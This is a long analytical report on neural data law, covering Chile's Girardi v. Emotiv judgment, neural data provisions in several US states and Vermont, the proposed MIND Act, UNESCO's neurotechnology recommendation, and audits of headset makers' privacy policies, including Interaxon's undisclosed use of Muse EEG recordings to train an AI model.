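The health and customs authorities gave their views before the appeals court ruled. In April 2023 the Public Health Institute reported that the Insight needed no authorisation for sale in Chile, although importing it required a customs destination certificate. The health ministry agreed that no authorisation was needed to sell it. Customs confirmed that the certificate was required and said that it was missing from the file for Girardi's headset. The Supreme Court asked the institute and customs to study the device thoroughly in light of its judgment.

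Customs answered in January 2024 that it would follow the institute's classification. The institute reviewed the whole file and consulted four outside experts, who agreed with it that the Insight is not a medical device. Stanford Law School explains that Chilean rules classify a product by the purpose for which a company markets it, not by whether it uses EEG. EMOTIV states that it does not design or intend its products for diagnosis or treatment. The institute's technical report dates from March 2024, and a formal resolution on the headset followed on 31 May.

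The headset was therefore outside the institute's ordinary powers, as the institute had indicated a year earlier. The institute also told the appeals court, which was overseeing compliance, that the judges had picked the wrong agency. Under the regulations for Law 20.120, the health ministry's regional offices supervise research on human beings, so the institute said the courts should turn to the regional office if they wanted to treat the Insight as a research instrument.

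Bravo sees this outcome as proof that the court should have deferred to the experts. He accepts that judges may overrule an agency, but says they should identify a clear error, explain it, annul the decision and send the matter back. The Supreme Court did none of this. Contreras, working from the text of the law, similarly concludes that the court asked for a review that no statute empowers the institute to carry out. If lawmakers take the clause seriously, he writes, they should consider creating that power. The pending neurotechnology bill would do so.

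Bravo goes too far in two places. He says that the agencies had evaluated the headset's risks and exempted it on the evidence, but the replies he quotes only apply a legal classification and do not describe any test of the device or of how Emotiv handles data. The judges were probably right that no Chilean authority had examined those questions. Bravo also argues that if the Insight is not a medical device, it cannot be used for scientific research on people, so Law 20.120 does not apply and Emotiv did nothing illegal. That does not follow, because psychologists run studies with ordinary cameras and computers, and the law on research consent does not depend on the equipment.

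He is more convincing about the customs certificate. It only allows goods to travel from customs to their destination by an approved route, and has nothing to do with whether a product is safe or lawful to sell. When someone buys an item abroad for personal use, the buyer has to request the certificate. On this reading, Girardi was responsible for the missing document that the court counted against Emotiv.

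The lawyer Maite Sanz de Galdeano, whom Bravo quotes, defends the demand for a review as an application of the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures when risks are uncertain. She thinks the court was right to require more protection because nobody yet knows the risks of brain data. This is a good argument for giving some authority the job of conducting such reviews, but it does not show that the institute already had that job.

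### Deletion, sales and later cases

Two courts ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's recordings, and the company had said it was willing to do so. As reported, neither order provides for anyone to verify the deletion. Bravo describes the replies from customs and the institute at the compliance stage but does not mention any confirmation that the recordings were deleted.

The judgment left Emotiv free to keep selling the Insight during the agencies' review. The institute's finding then removed the most obvious ground for stopping sales, because a product that is not a medical device does not need the institute's registration. Each imported headset still needed the customs certificate.

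Chilean judgments bind only the parties to the case, so another Emotiv customer who wanted the same result would have to bring a new claim. Lower courts may follow the Supreme Court's reasoning but do not have to. In July 2024 the Valparaíso court of appeals rejected a *recurso de protección* about a company that gave people cryptocurrency in exchange for iris scans. It did so mainly because the claimant had sued the wrong party and had not proved that the scan took place or that the claim was filed in time. According to Bravo, the judges also considered ordinary lawsuits the proper way to settle whether the practice was legal. The case is therefore weak evidence about the influence of Girardi v. Emotiv, but it shows that the stricter view of the *recurso de protección* persisted after the Supreme Court's judgment.

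### An insider as claimant

Girardi was an unusual customer. He is a physician who had spent years campaigning for neurorights, and he knew before recording that his data would stay in Emotiv's cloud. Pino Pino invokes the legal principle that people may not go back on their own conduct. Girardi accepted the terms at each step, complained that the device had recorded his brain activity, which is what it was made to do, and sued over data he could have asked the company to delete.

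This criticism is fair when applied to the claim of harm. Nobody misled Girardi, so his experience is poor evidence that headset buyers fail to understand what they agree to. The criticism has less force against the ruling on research consent. If a company must ask customers for specific consent before using their recordings for research, an expert who was never asked has the same complaint as a beginner.

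Girardi's supporters have been open that this was a test case. Moisés Sánchez, Kamanau's executive director, and Colombara write in their introduction to the collection that they needed a precedent to expose the companies' "toxic" business model and to confirm the new constitutional protection in court. This is strategic litigation, in which an organisation picks a claimant and a set of facts to obtain a ruling that matters beyond the individual case.

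There is a good argument for bringing a test case like this one, because a clause as general as Chile's acquires precise content only when judges apply it to particular facts. Ordinary customers have little reason to pay lawyers over a few minutes of EEG recordings, and most will never learn what happens to the recordings. Without a determined claimant and free legal help, a first case might have taken many years to reach the courts. Cornejo-Plaza, in her own essay for the collection, values the judgment for this reason, although she concedes that it concentrates on consent and personal data and leaves mental privacy undeveloped.

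A test case clarifies what a right means only if the court has to interpret that right to reach its decision. Here it did not have to, because Emotiv was willing to delete the recordings and older laws covered most of the complaint. Eduardo Bertoni, a human rights lawyer and another contributor to the collection, cites the judgment as proof that existing rights are sufficient. He notes that the court relied on treaties and declarations already in place, and that nobody thinks medicine requires "cardio-rights".

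Girardi v. Emotiv left open what counts as information derived from brain activity, and whether the clause binds a private company before Congress has passed the statute. A judge would have to decide both questions if a company refused to delete a coded research copy, or sold a mood score that its software had calculated from a customer's recordings.

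## Defining the protected data: laws and standards after Chile

A legislator who wants to follow Chile has to choose whether to protect a person's mind, the signal a device records, or an inference software draws about the person. Chile's clause names brain activity and the information that comes from it, and leaves the details to Congress. Most US states that have legislated since then chose the signal, adding neural data to privacy laws that already gave companies duties and named an enforcer.

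A right over the mind covers every threat to it, but a company can't tell from the right alone what it has to do. A rule about signals is easier to follow, but it doesn't cover a company that learns the same information from someone's messages. A rule about inferences covers that company too, but it has to allow harmless ones.

### Four state laws compared

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos writes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can pursue unfair or deceptive uses of neural data under its general powers. Detailed rules come from the states. Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut each amended an existing law in 2024 or 2025.

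Their definitions refer to the central nervous system, which is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system, which is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body.

| | Colorado | California | Montana | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 2024 | January 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Nervous system | Central and peripheral | Central and peripheral | Central and peripheral | Central only |
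| Must identification be the purpose? | Arguably yes | No | No | No |
| Inferences from non-neural data | Not mentioned | Excluded | Physical effects such as breathing rate excluded | Not mentioned |
| Consent | Needed in advance | Not needed in advance; people can limit use and opt out of sale | Express consent, with separate consent for several further uses | Needed in advance |
| Enforcer | Attorney general and district attorneys | Privacy agency and attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

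None of the four laws gives people a general right to sue over misuse of their neural data. A Chilean can file a *recurso de protección*, but a headset user in Connecticut depends on the attorney general to act.

Whether a definition covers peripheral nerves as well as the central nervous system matters for products that never touch the head. A wristband that reads the electrical signals travelling to the hand could fall under the Colorado and California definitions, but not under Connecticut's. Covering peripheral nerves can also make a definition too broad. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, written for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that nerves take part in almost everything the body does. Read literally, such a definition could treat moving a computer mouse as generating neural data.

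### Colorado: data used to identify people

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) opens with findings that would justify a broad law. The legislators found that people who wear a neurotechnology device can't choose which information it picks up, and are unlikely to know how much a company could decode from that information, now or later. They also found that such devices operated without data protection standards outside medicine.

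The definitions that follow may cover much less. The law adds "biological data", which "includes neural data", to the list of sensitive data, but defines it as data about the body that someone uses, or intends to use, for identification. Victory reads this to mean that neural data count as sensitive only when a company uses them to identify someone. A meditation app that stores EEG recordings only to show its users a calmness score might therefore not need their consent under the law. Since companies rarely use neural data for identification, Victory doubts that the law covers many consumer products.

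A court could conclude that the legislators meant to protect all neural data and expressed it badly. The findings list neural data separately from biological data, without the condition about identification, and state that neural data always contain information that may link them to a person. But the findings are only a guide to interpretation, and a company would rely on the definition.

### California: data used to draw inferences

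California's law, SB 1223, covers information generated by measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, but excludes information inferred from "nonneural information". The definition has no identification requirement. Victory ranks it as roughly the broadest of the four definitions.

The protection attached to it is weaker than in Colorado or Connecticut. Companies can collect neural data without asking permission. The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026), a briefing for Vermont's legislature, explains that users can ask to see, correct or delete their data, limit its use and opt out of its sale, but these rights do little for users who never exercise them. The stricter rules for sensitive information also apply only when a company uses the data to infer characteristics about a person, so a company that only stores raw recordings has no more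 duties than it would for a postal address.

That condition has the advantage of tying the extra protection to the act that threatens mental privacy. But it works badly for recordings that a company keeps now and analyses years later with better software, one of the risks that Colorado's legislators described.

### Montana: strong duties, and perhaps nobody to bear them

On paper, Montana has the most detailed consent rules. Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) extends the state's law on genetic privacy to "neurotechnology data". A company must first get express consent that describes how it will use the data. It then needs:

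- separate express consent to pass the data to a third party, which it must name;
- separate express consent for uses beyond the product's primary purpose;
- informed express consent to transfer the data for research;
- express consent to sell the data or to base marketing on them.

The company must also let people see and delete their data and withdraw consent. Montana's rule on research resembles the one Chile's Supreme Court applied to Emotiv, but Montana's legislators wrote it in advance and did not need to treat a headset customer as a research subject.

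Montana's law also requires the authorities to get a search warrant or an investigative subpoena before searching a consumer neurotechnology database, so mental privacy there is strong but not absolute.

All the duties on companies fall on an "entity", however, and the legislators kept the old definition of that word, which is an organisation that sells genetic tests to consumers or that collects, uses or analyses genetic data. A headset maker does none of these things, and the definition of express consent also still mentions only genetic data. Victory thinks the legislators may have kept the old wording by accident, and a court might try to interpret the law to fit their purpose, since it would otherwise protect neurotechnology data almost only when genetics companies hold it. Until a court does so, a headset company has a good argument that the consent rules don't apply to it.

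This is a drawback of amending an existing law, an approach that otherwise has much in its favour. The amendment inherits an enforcer and a set of duties, but also limits written for a different industry.

### Connecticut: a narrow signal and a strict idea of consent

Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) has the shortest definition: any information generated by measuring the activity of a person's central nervous system. This covers data from EEG headsets and brain implants but not from most wearables. Victory questions whether anyone can cleanly separate the central and peripheral nervous systems, since they constantly exchange signals, and notes that pupils, breathing and heart rate can reveal a reaction just as well.

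Connecticut's consent rules address a problem Girardi raised in Chile, which is that nobody reads an app's terms. Accepting general terms of use that mix data processing with unrelated matters does not count as consent. Under this rule, Emotiv could not have relied on a customer's acceptance of its general terms. Agreement that a company obtains through a "dark pattern" does not count either. The act defines a dark pattern as an interface that substantially subverts or impairs a person's autonomy, decision-making or choice.

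The act also treats data as de-identified only if nobody could reasonably link them to a person, the company publicly commits not to re-identify them, and it binds anyone who receives them to the same conditions. A research copy with the names removed would probably fail the first requirement if it still carried an account number.

The act covers small companies because it applies to any business that processes sensitive data, with an exception for payments. But it protects people only as consumers, and its definition of a consumer excludes someone whose employer requires them to wear a headset, even though workers are less free to refuse than customers.

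### Why the states left other inferences out

Victory sees little sense in protecting a conclusion about someone's emotions when it comes from their nerves but not when it comes from the rest of their body. If software infers from heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech that a person is afraid, the result is as intimate as anything an EEG headset could produce, and may be more accurate. Susser and Cabrera made the same complaint about brain-centred rights, and it applies directly to the exclusions in California and Montana.

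The Neurorights Foundation defends the exclusions and advises other states to copy them. It cites the American Medical Association, whose policy-making body resolved in June 2025 to oppose any definition of neural data that includes inferences from non-neural information. That body argued that readings from other biosensors are a distinct kind of data with their own regulatory needs. This is a fair argument for covering the two kinds of data in separate laws, but it doesn't justify failing to write a law for the other biosensor data.

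The Foundation's other reasons are that such data are much less sensitive than neural data, and that each type has its own companies ready to fight regulation. The claim about sensitivity is weak for consumer products. EEG from a headset reveals little more than how alert or engaged someone is, while a year of private messages can reveal their politics, health and relationships.

The political argument is stronger. According to the Foundation, legislators in all four states considered the broader approach and rejected it. The narrower bills then passed with almost no votes against them. California's senate approved its bill 38–0 and the assembly 76–0, while Montana's house voted 99–0. But *SB 1223*, a California State Assembly committee analysis, lists the state Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups as opponents of the California bill, and the American Academy of Neurology among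 its supporters. A wider bill would have affected many more companies.

So the states made a trade like the one Chile's senators made in April 2021, when they won unanimous support by removing the demanding parts of the text. But the American laws still impose duties on companies, at least where the definitions work.

Some people would stop distinguishing data by source altogether. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues that laws based on use would protect basic researchers and let science continue. A scientist and an advertiser may hold identical recordings, but only the advertiser would use them to sell something. Victory similarly advises lawmakers to decide which uses or outcomes worry them. However, how a company uses data is harder to prove than where the data came from. An inspector can see whether a company sells a headband, but needs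 access to its software to find out what it infers from a heartbeat.

### The laws of 2026

State legislators introduced nine neural data bills in the first six weeks of 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026). The bills differed widely. An Alabama bill would have held companies to the uses that an average customer reasonably expects. An Illinois bill would have let people sue, and would have presumed at least $10,000 in damage whenever a company unlawfully passed on their neural data. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) found that some proposals expressly counted information derived from behaviour as neural data, while others excluded it. Virginia's bill, which would have treated neural data as biometric data, failed in February, according to LegiList's *HB 654* (2026).

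Vermont came closest to Chile's approach. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which the governor signed on 18 May, recognises six individual rights, including mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought, and protection from unauthorised changes to "mental functions critical to personality". One gives each individual the right to "change an individual's decision regarding neurotechnology". The drafters presumably meant that people may change their own minds, but they didn't specify whose decision it is.

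Vermont's original bill defined brain-computer interfaces and "conscious bypass", banned using an interface to bypass someone's conscious decisions without specific written consent, and let people sue. Legislators removed all of this, so the final act has no definitions, no duties for companies and no remedies. Like Chile, Vermont has stated the rights before setting the rules. The act requires an advisory council on AI to recommend definitions and protections by 15 January 2027.

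Vermont also passed an ordinary privacy law in June, which is likely to do more for headset users. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) reports that the law classifies neural data as sensitive, requires companies to get consent before processing it, and lets people see the inferences companies have drawn about them from personal data. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, but legislators added a warning that they will consider letting individuals sue if the attorney general doesn't get enough money for the work. The law takes effect in January 2028.

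**California** extended protection furthest beyond neural signals, though only at work. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes devices that, combined with algorithms, predict when a person will be most productive and when they should take a break. The state's new workplace surveillance law, AB 1883, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect employees' neural data or to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state. The second ban applies whatever signal the software uses, including faces, typing, emails and readings from a headband.

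Legislators narrowed the bill as they amended it. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), a record of its successive versions, shows that it once also barred employers, with some exceptions, from using surveillance tools to infer other things, including religious beliefs and disability. It also once let employees sue employers themselves. The final version leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a penalty of up to $500 per violation. It exempts some aircraft and defence work, and says that the ban does not prevent an employer from using surveillance tools "to ensure safety". An employer could cite this provision to defend a headband that detects tired drivers.

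The governor signed the law on 30 September. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), a bill-tracking page, notes that most California laws take effect on the following 1 January.

### The MIND Act

Congress could replace this patchwork with one national standard, but the main federal proposal would begin with just a study. Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, all Democrats, introduced the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or MIND Act, in September 2025. The bill would direct the FTC to study how the law should govern neural data "and other related data" and to report within a year on risks and gaps in the law. The White House science office would also have to issue guidance on federal agencies' use of some neurotechnology, according to Inside Privacy (2025).

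The proposed MIND Act defines neural data as information obtained by measuring the central or peripheral nervous system with neurotechnology. The study it calls for would also cover related data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025) explains that these include other data that can reveal cognitive, emotional or psychological states. The sponsors thus left open whether the law should protect such related data, which the states had mostly decided not to do.

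The act would impose no duties on companies. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*, a bill tracker, still listed it in committee in mid-2026.

### Latin America and Spain

Several Latin American proposals follow Chile more closely and put the right in a constitution. *Hands off my brainwaves*, a Context news report from the month after the Emotiv judgment, describes a constitutional reform that legislators presented in Mexico's Chamber of Deputies in August 2023. The reform would have protected the privacy and integrity of people's mental activity. A similar proposal in Brazil's Congress also included transparency for the algorithms that process brain data, and campaigners had suggested one in Uruguay.

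In December 2023, the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul acted ahead of the national Congress by amending its constitution to add mental integrity to the values that state science and technology policy must respect. The amendment binds state institutions when they make that policy but places no specific duty on headset companies. The state had little room to go further on data, because the federal constitution reserves legislation on personal data to the national Congress.

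Spain's Charter of Digital Rights, which the government presented in July 2021, is slightly older than Chile's published amendment. One section says that the law may regulate neurotechnology to protect people's control over their identity, their freedom to decide, and the confidentiality of data about their brain processes. It also mentions the use of neurotechnology to distort people's decisions by feeding them incomplete or unwanted information, which is closer to manipulation than to a breach of privacy. The charter states that it has no legal force, so a Spaniard can't sue under it. In 2023, European ministers meeting in León signed a declaration in favour of neurotechnology that respects rights, but it is also non-binding.

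Regional bodies in the Americas have written more detailed texts. The Inter-American Juridical Committee, which advises the Organization of American States, adopted ten principles on neuroscience, neurotechnology and human rights in March 2023. In them, the committee treats neural data as highly sensitive, calls for express and informed consent, and asks states to provide supervision and effective remedies. The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament has produced a model law on neurorights. Neither text binds national legislatures, but they can copy from either. A judge could also cite the principles when interpreting a constitution, as Chile's Supreme Court did with two UNESCO declarations.

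Binding national law would still leave two problems raised in Context's report. José Iglesias, a Uruguayan specialist in neurorights, said that foreign companies gather data in Latin America and store it elsewhere, which leaves users with little recourse. An Argentine lawyer feared that companies would satisfy any consent rule by asking people to tick a few boxes. Connecticut's definition of consent partly addresses her objection, but the general principles in these instruments do not.

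### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard on the subject, in November 2025. A UNESCO recommendation doesn't bind states in the way a treaty does. Governments have to bring it before their competent national authorities and report on what they have done, but they may decide not to implement it, and companies have no legal duty under it.

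It covers more than any of the American laws. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, advises against non-therapeutic use on children and young people, and warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or profile workers. It also draws attention to products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction.

UNESCO's Recommendation rejects the distinction that the American Medical Association had drawn a few months earlier. It asks governments to protect both neural data and non-neural data that allow someone to infer a person's mental state. Eye-tracking is a typical example, in which a camera measures where someone looks and software estimates their attention or interest. UNESCO bases protection on what the data can reveal, much more than on their source.

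The wider scope was easier to agree on because nobody has to enforce it. A state that made it law would have to decide when an inference is serious enough to require consent. Otherwise, the rule would also cover a music app that suggests cheerful songs.

### Four pieces of information about one person

Suppose a person uses an EEG headset, a smartwatch and a chatbot, and companies hold four items about them: a raw EEG trace, a stress score that software computed from the trace, a guess from their heart rate that they are anxious, and a guess from their chat messages that they have lost their religious faith. The table applies the texts to each item. The entries for the California workplace law cover the case where an employer obtained the item with an AI surveillance tool.

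| Law or standard | EEG trace | Stress score from EEG | Emotion from heart rate | Belief from chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's clause | Covered | Probably covered | Probably not | Not covered |
| Colorado | Neural data, but perhaps sensitive only if used for identification | Same doubt | Possibly neural data; same doubt | Sensitive as religious belief |
| California, consumer law | Covered; stricter rules if used for inferences | Probably covered | Probably not neural data | Sensitive as religious belief |
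| California, workplace law | Collection banned | Banned | Banned | Not banned |
| Montana | Covered, but perhaps not if a headset company holds it | Same doubt | Probably excluded | Not covered |
| Connecticut | Covered | Probably covered | Not neural data; perhaps health data | Sensitive as religious belief |
| UNESCO (not binding) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear |

Every drafter had the EEG trace in mind, and all the definitions include it. The gaps are in Colorado's condition about identification and Montana's definition of an entity.

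The stress score is harder to classify, because a company can argue, as it could under Chile's bill, that software produced the score and that only the trace came from measurement. That argument is weaker in the United States. California's law excludes inferences from non-neural information, which suggests that it covers inferences from neural information. Connecticut's law protects "any information" generated by measuring the central nervous system. In Chile, Stanford Law School reads the constitution's phrase about derived information as covering more than the raw signal, but finds it unclear how much more.

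The laws differ most on **emotion guessed from heart rate**. The peripheral nervous system helps to control the heart, so a user in Colorado could argue that a heart-rate reading measures that system's activity. A company in California would argue that its sensor measures blood flow, and that anything about nerves or feelings is inferred from non-neural information. Montana doesn't name heart rate among the physical effects it excludes, but its list is open-ended and includes breathing rate. In Connecticut the user would have to rely on the rules for health data, which cover personal data that a company uses to identify someone's mental health condition, diagnosis or status. That clearly includes an anxiety disorder, but may not include brief nervousness before a meeting. Only California's workplace law settles the question, because it bans inferring the emotion.

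**A belief guessed from chat messages** is outside every definition of neural data, so any protection it has comes from older categories. Connecticut treats data that reveal religious beliefs as sensitive, and Revision Legal's *California Adds “Neural Data” to Consumer Privacy Protection Act* lists religious or philosophical beliefs among California's sensitive categories. California also protects the contents of messages, but not from the business meant to receive them, here the chatbot company. UNESCO's reference to non-neural data might cover written messages, although a standard on neurotechnology is an awkward basis for regulating a chatbot.

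These older categories depend on what the belief is about. If the chatbot company predicts how the user will vote, nothing on Connecticut's list of sensitive data clearly covers that prediction. The company would need consent to process an EEG trace that shows little more than whether the user is alert, but it would not need the same consent to process the prediction.

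## Checking whether anyone has been protected

A law can cover a person's EEG recordings without making that person any safer. Suppose a company misuses a headset user's recordings. For the law to protect this user and others, six things have to go right:

1. Coverage: the law applies to this person, this product and this company.
2. Notice: the user, or someone acting for them, can find out what the company did.
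3. Forum: a court or authority will hear the complaint, at a cost the user can afford.
4. Remedy: the court or authority can order something that stops or repairs the harm.
5. Compliance: the company obeys the order, and somebody checks.
6. Wider change: the company and its competitors also treat their other customers better.

Most of these depend on the ones before them. A user who never notices the misuse will not reach a court, and an order that nobody checks may change nothing. Only wider change can happen without the others, because a company may obey a law that nobody has ever used against it. The test therefore has to cover how companies behave as well as court cases.

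### Chile's record

The table applies the test to Girardi v. Emotiv, the best-documented use of Chile's clause.

| Link | What happened | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The Supreme Court applied the constitution to a foreign seller of a non-medical headset | Yes for recordings; unclear for scores computed from them |
| Notice | Girardi knew that his recordings were in Emotiv's cloud | Yes for him; doubtful for most buyers |
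| Forum | The *recurso de protección* reached a company with no office in Chile | Yes, though the case took about sixteen months and a foundation sponsored it |
| Remedy | Two courts ordered Emotiv to delete his data | Yes for him |
| Compliance | Neither order, as reported, provided for anyone to verify the deletion | Unknown |
| Wider change | Emotiv stayed free to sell the headset, and no agency took charge of it | No sign of it |

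The deletion order did not depend on the new clause, since the court of appeals had ordered deletion without it. Stanford Law School, however, calls the order a real remedy and takes it as evidence that Chile's neurorights are more than symbolic.

The case also makes violations seem easier to notice than they are, because Girardi was not a typical customer. Most buyers would need an inspector to check for them, but Chile's new data protection law, which provides for inspectors, will not apply until October 2027.

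The case did not lead to wider change. The judgment bound Emotiv only in its dealings with Girardi, and the agencies' review imposed no new duties on the company. Emotiv did rewrite its privacy policy during the lawsuit, but the new version stopped counting EEG data as personal information, which was not the change Girardi wanted.

### Enforcement of the later laws

Press reports and legal commentary up to late 2026 mention no enforcement action, fine or lawsuit under the neural data provisions of Colorado, California, Montana or Connecticut. Attorneys general may have opened or settled inquiries without attracting coverage. In early 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised companies to expect active enforcement as newer proposals became law.

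| Law | In force | Weakest link | Public enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Coverage: perhaps only data used to identify people | None reported |
| California, consumer law | January 2025 | Notice: users must discover a practice and then opt out | None reported |
| Montana | October 2025 | Coverage: perhaps only companies that handle genetic data | None reported |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Forum: only the attorney general can act | None reported |
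| Vermont, neurological rights act | Signed May 2026 | Forum and remedy: the act provides neither | Nothing to enforce yet |
| California, workplace law | Probably January 2027 | Too early to judge | Not yet possible |
| Vermont, privacy law | January 2028 | Too early to judge | Not yet possible |
| Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil | December 2023 | Coverage: binds state institutions, not headset companies | Unclear |

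The Brazilian state's amendment could still influence a judge, but whether any court there has used it remains to be established.

Even a law with workable definitions may not cover the companies that collect neural data. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, leaves open how far state privacy laws apply to consumer neurotechnology companies. Some companies may be too small, since some of these laws apply only to businesses above a certain revenue or number of customers.

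American users may be best protected by a law that doesn't mention the brain. Davis Wright Tremaine points to Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which covers consumer health data outside hospitals and lets individuals sue. An FTC rule also requires health apps, including those that track sleep or mental health, to report data breaches. Individuals' access to court under the neural data laws themselves is unlikely to improve soon, because most of the 2026 bills that Cooley reviewed leave enforcement mainly to attorneys general.

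### The 2024 audit of company policies

If the laws deter companies, the companies' published policies ought to improve. In *Safeguarding Brain Data*, Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) provide a baseline from before most of the laws took effect. They searched online for devices that record neural data and that anyone can buy without a health professional, and found 30 companies selling them. They left out medical devices, products for businesses, and stimulators that record nothing. The sample included Emotiv and Interaxon, the Canadian maker of the Muse headband for sleep and meditation.

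Two researchers coded each company's policies separately, and a third helped to settle disagreements. The team also wrote to every company for missing documents, up to three times, and 11 replied. Their main counts were:

- 13 companies mentioned neural data in their policies, nine mentioned the product but not neural data, and eight had policies only about their websites.
- 20 said they could share personal information with third parties in some circumstances, one said it could not, and nine were unclear.
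- Two implied that they sold data, four said they did not, and 24 did not mention sales.
- 16 let users withdraw consent in some circumstances, 14 let them delete data, and 12 allowed both.
- Ten promised to notify customers meaningfully when their data practices changed.

The report's headline figures make the companies look worse than these counts do. Genser and colleagues write that 29 of the 30 companies can transfer data to third parties, but that total includes the nine whose policies were unclear. Their estimate that over 85 percent could sell consumer data includes the 24 that did not mention sales. It is sensible for a buyer to assume that a company may do what its policy doesn't rule out, but this is not evidence that any company sold a recording. They also say that 60 percent of the companies gave no information about neural data, although their count of 17 out of 30 is 57 percent.

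The audit covered only documents and draws no conclusions about what the companies intended or whether they broke the law. Its sample may also be a small part of the market. The Centre for Future Generations' *Promise and peril* counts 153 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024, up from 41 in 2014, although it may define the industry more broadly than the audit does.

The auditors had an interest in the result. Yuste chairs the Neurorights Foundation, Genser is its outside general counsel, and Damianos works at Genser's firm. The Foundation was campaigning for state laws on neural data, and the audit supported its case. The findings are still usable because of the separate coding and published counts, which let readers check the totals and ignore the tone.

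Genser and colleagues found that companies often gave rights such as data deletion only to people in certain places, for example the European Union. The most likely explanation is that companies include these rights in their policies only where a general data protection law requires them. If so, enforceable law affects what headset makers promise, even when it was not written for neural data.

### A second survey in 2026

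In November 2026, *Science* published a year-long investigation of 57 companies that collect neural data. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) reports the investigation's main figures, three of which roughly match questions in the 2024 audit.

| Finding | 2024 audit, 30 companies | *Science*, 57 companies |
|---|---|---|
| States that it does not sell users' data | 4 (13%) | 6 (11%) |
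| Says data may pass to a new owner of the business | 12 (40%) | More than two-thirds |
| Has no policy covering the product | 8 (27%) | 15 (26%) |

Three of the four state laws took effect between August 2024 and October 2025, and these figures show no improvement over the period. The comparison is rough, because the samples differ and the questions probably did too. The rise in the middle row may reflect more disclosure, since 18 of the 30 companies in 2024 didn't say what would happen to data if the business were sold. But if the laws had strongly deterred companies, more of them would probably have a policy for the device and rule out selling brain data.

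Open Knowledge Foundation's *The neurotech booth at RightsCon that never happened* (2026) describes a separate catalogue of devices sold to the public. The catalogue's compilers also found ambiguous privacy policies, recordings that cross borders, and companies that reserve the right to use data for secondary purposes.

### The Muse recordings

The *Science* investigation also found that Interaxon had used about 50,000 hours of Muse customers' EEG recordings to train a "brain foundation model", an AI system that learns general patterns from a large body of brain data. A reader of the company's privacy policy would have missed this, and according to Tech Times UK, Interaxon had not explicitly told customers. When the journalists asked, its chief marketing officer accepted that it should have told customers, and the company changed the policy to disclose that it uses de-identified data for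 training.

Interaxon had removed names and email addresses first, but that may not make the recordings anonymous. Tech Times UK cites a 2018 study in which researchers identified people from their resting EEG with 88.4 percent accuracy. However, the study had only 17 participants, and nobody has shown that the same method works on Muse recordings.

Whether Interaxon broke any of the state laws depends on when it trained the model, where the customers lived and whether the recordings still counted as personal data. Either way, customers had no practical means of noticing the training, so the notice link failed for all of them until journalists reported it. The remedy link is also weak, because deleting a recording, which is what Girardi won in court, does not undo what a model has already learned from it. Bradbury (2026), in *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training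 AI*, calls removing that influence extremely difficult. To make deletion effective, legislators would have to require consent before training, or let an authority order companies to retrain or withdraw a model.

Questions from the press prompted Interaxon to change its terms for all its customers, which is more than the Chilean judgment is known to have achieved. But the new terms disclosed the practice without ending it.

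### The senators' request to the FTC

Three US senators had warned about this use of brain data eighteen months earlier, in April 2025. In a letter reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Call on FTC to Protect Consumers’ Neural Data*, they wrote that people who use a device for medical or cognitive support "should not later learn their brain signals trained an AI system". They cited a 2024 review of company policies, apparently the Foundation's audit.

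The senators asked the FTC to do six things:

- investigate whether neurotechnology companies were treating customers unfairly or deceptively;
- use its power to compel companies to report how they handle neural data and who else gets access to it;
- explain how its existing privacy standards apply, especially to products for teenagers;
- enforce the children's online privacy law for neural data;
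- begin writing rules, including limits on secondary uses such as AI training;
- ensure basic standards of disclosure for every device, even when companies anonymise the data.

The compulsory reports could have made the largest difference. They would have fixed the problem with notice, because an authority would have learned about practices that appear in no policy. The senators asked for an answer within 30 days. In September they introduced the MIND Act, which would order the FTC to study the subject, so they evidently did not think the agency was already handling it adequately. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine still described the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices as the only federal regulation of neural data. That ban does not require a company to publish a privacy policy or let customers delete anything.

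### What the absence of cases can mean

A law that has produced no cases may be working perfectly or not at all. The lack of cases under the American laws has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

There may be too few headset users, or too little time may have passed, for many cases to arise. Connecticut's provision had been in force for only five months in early December 2026. Nobody has published a reliable count of headset users in the four states, and the Muse figure can't be converted into one, because 50,000 hours could be about 6,000 nights of sleep or 300,000 ten-minute meditations. If so, a small number of cases would reveal little about the quality of the laws.

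Undetected harm has the strongest direct evidence, because customers did not know about the Muse training until journalists investigated. An attorney general who waits for complaints will receive few about practices hidden from customers.

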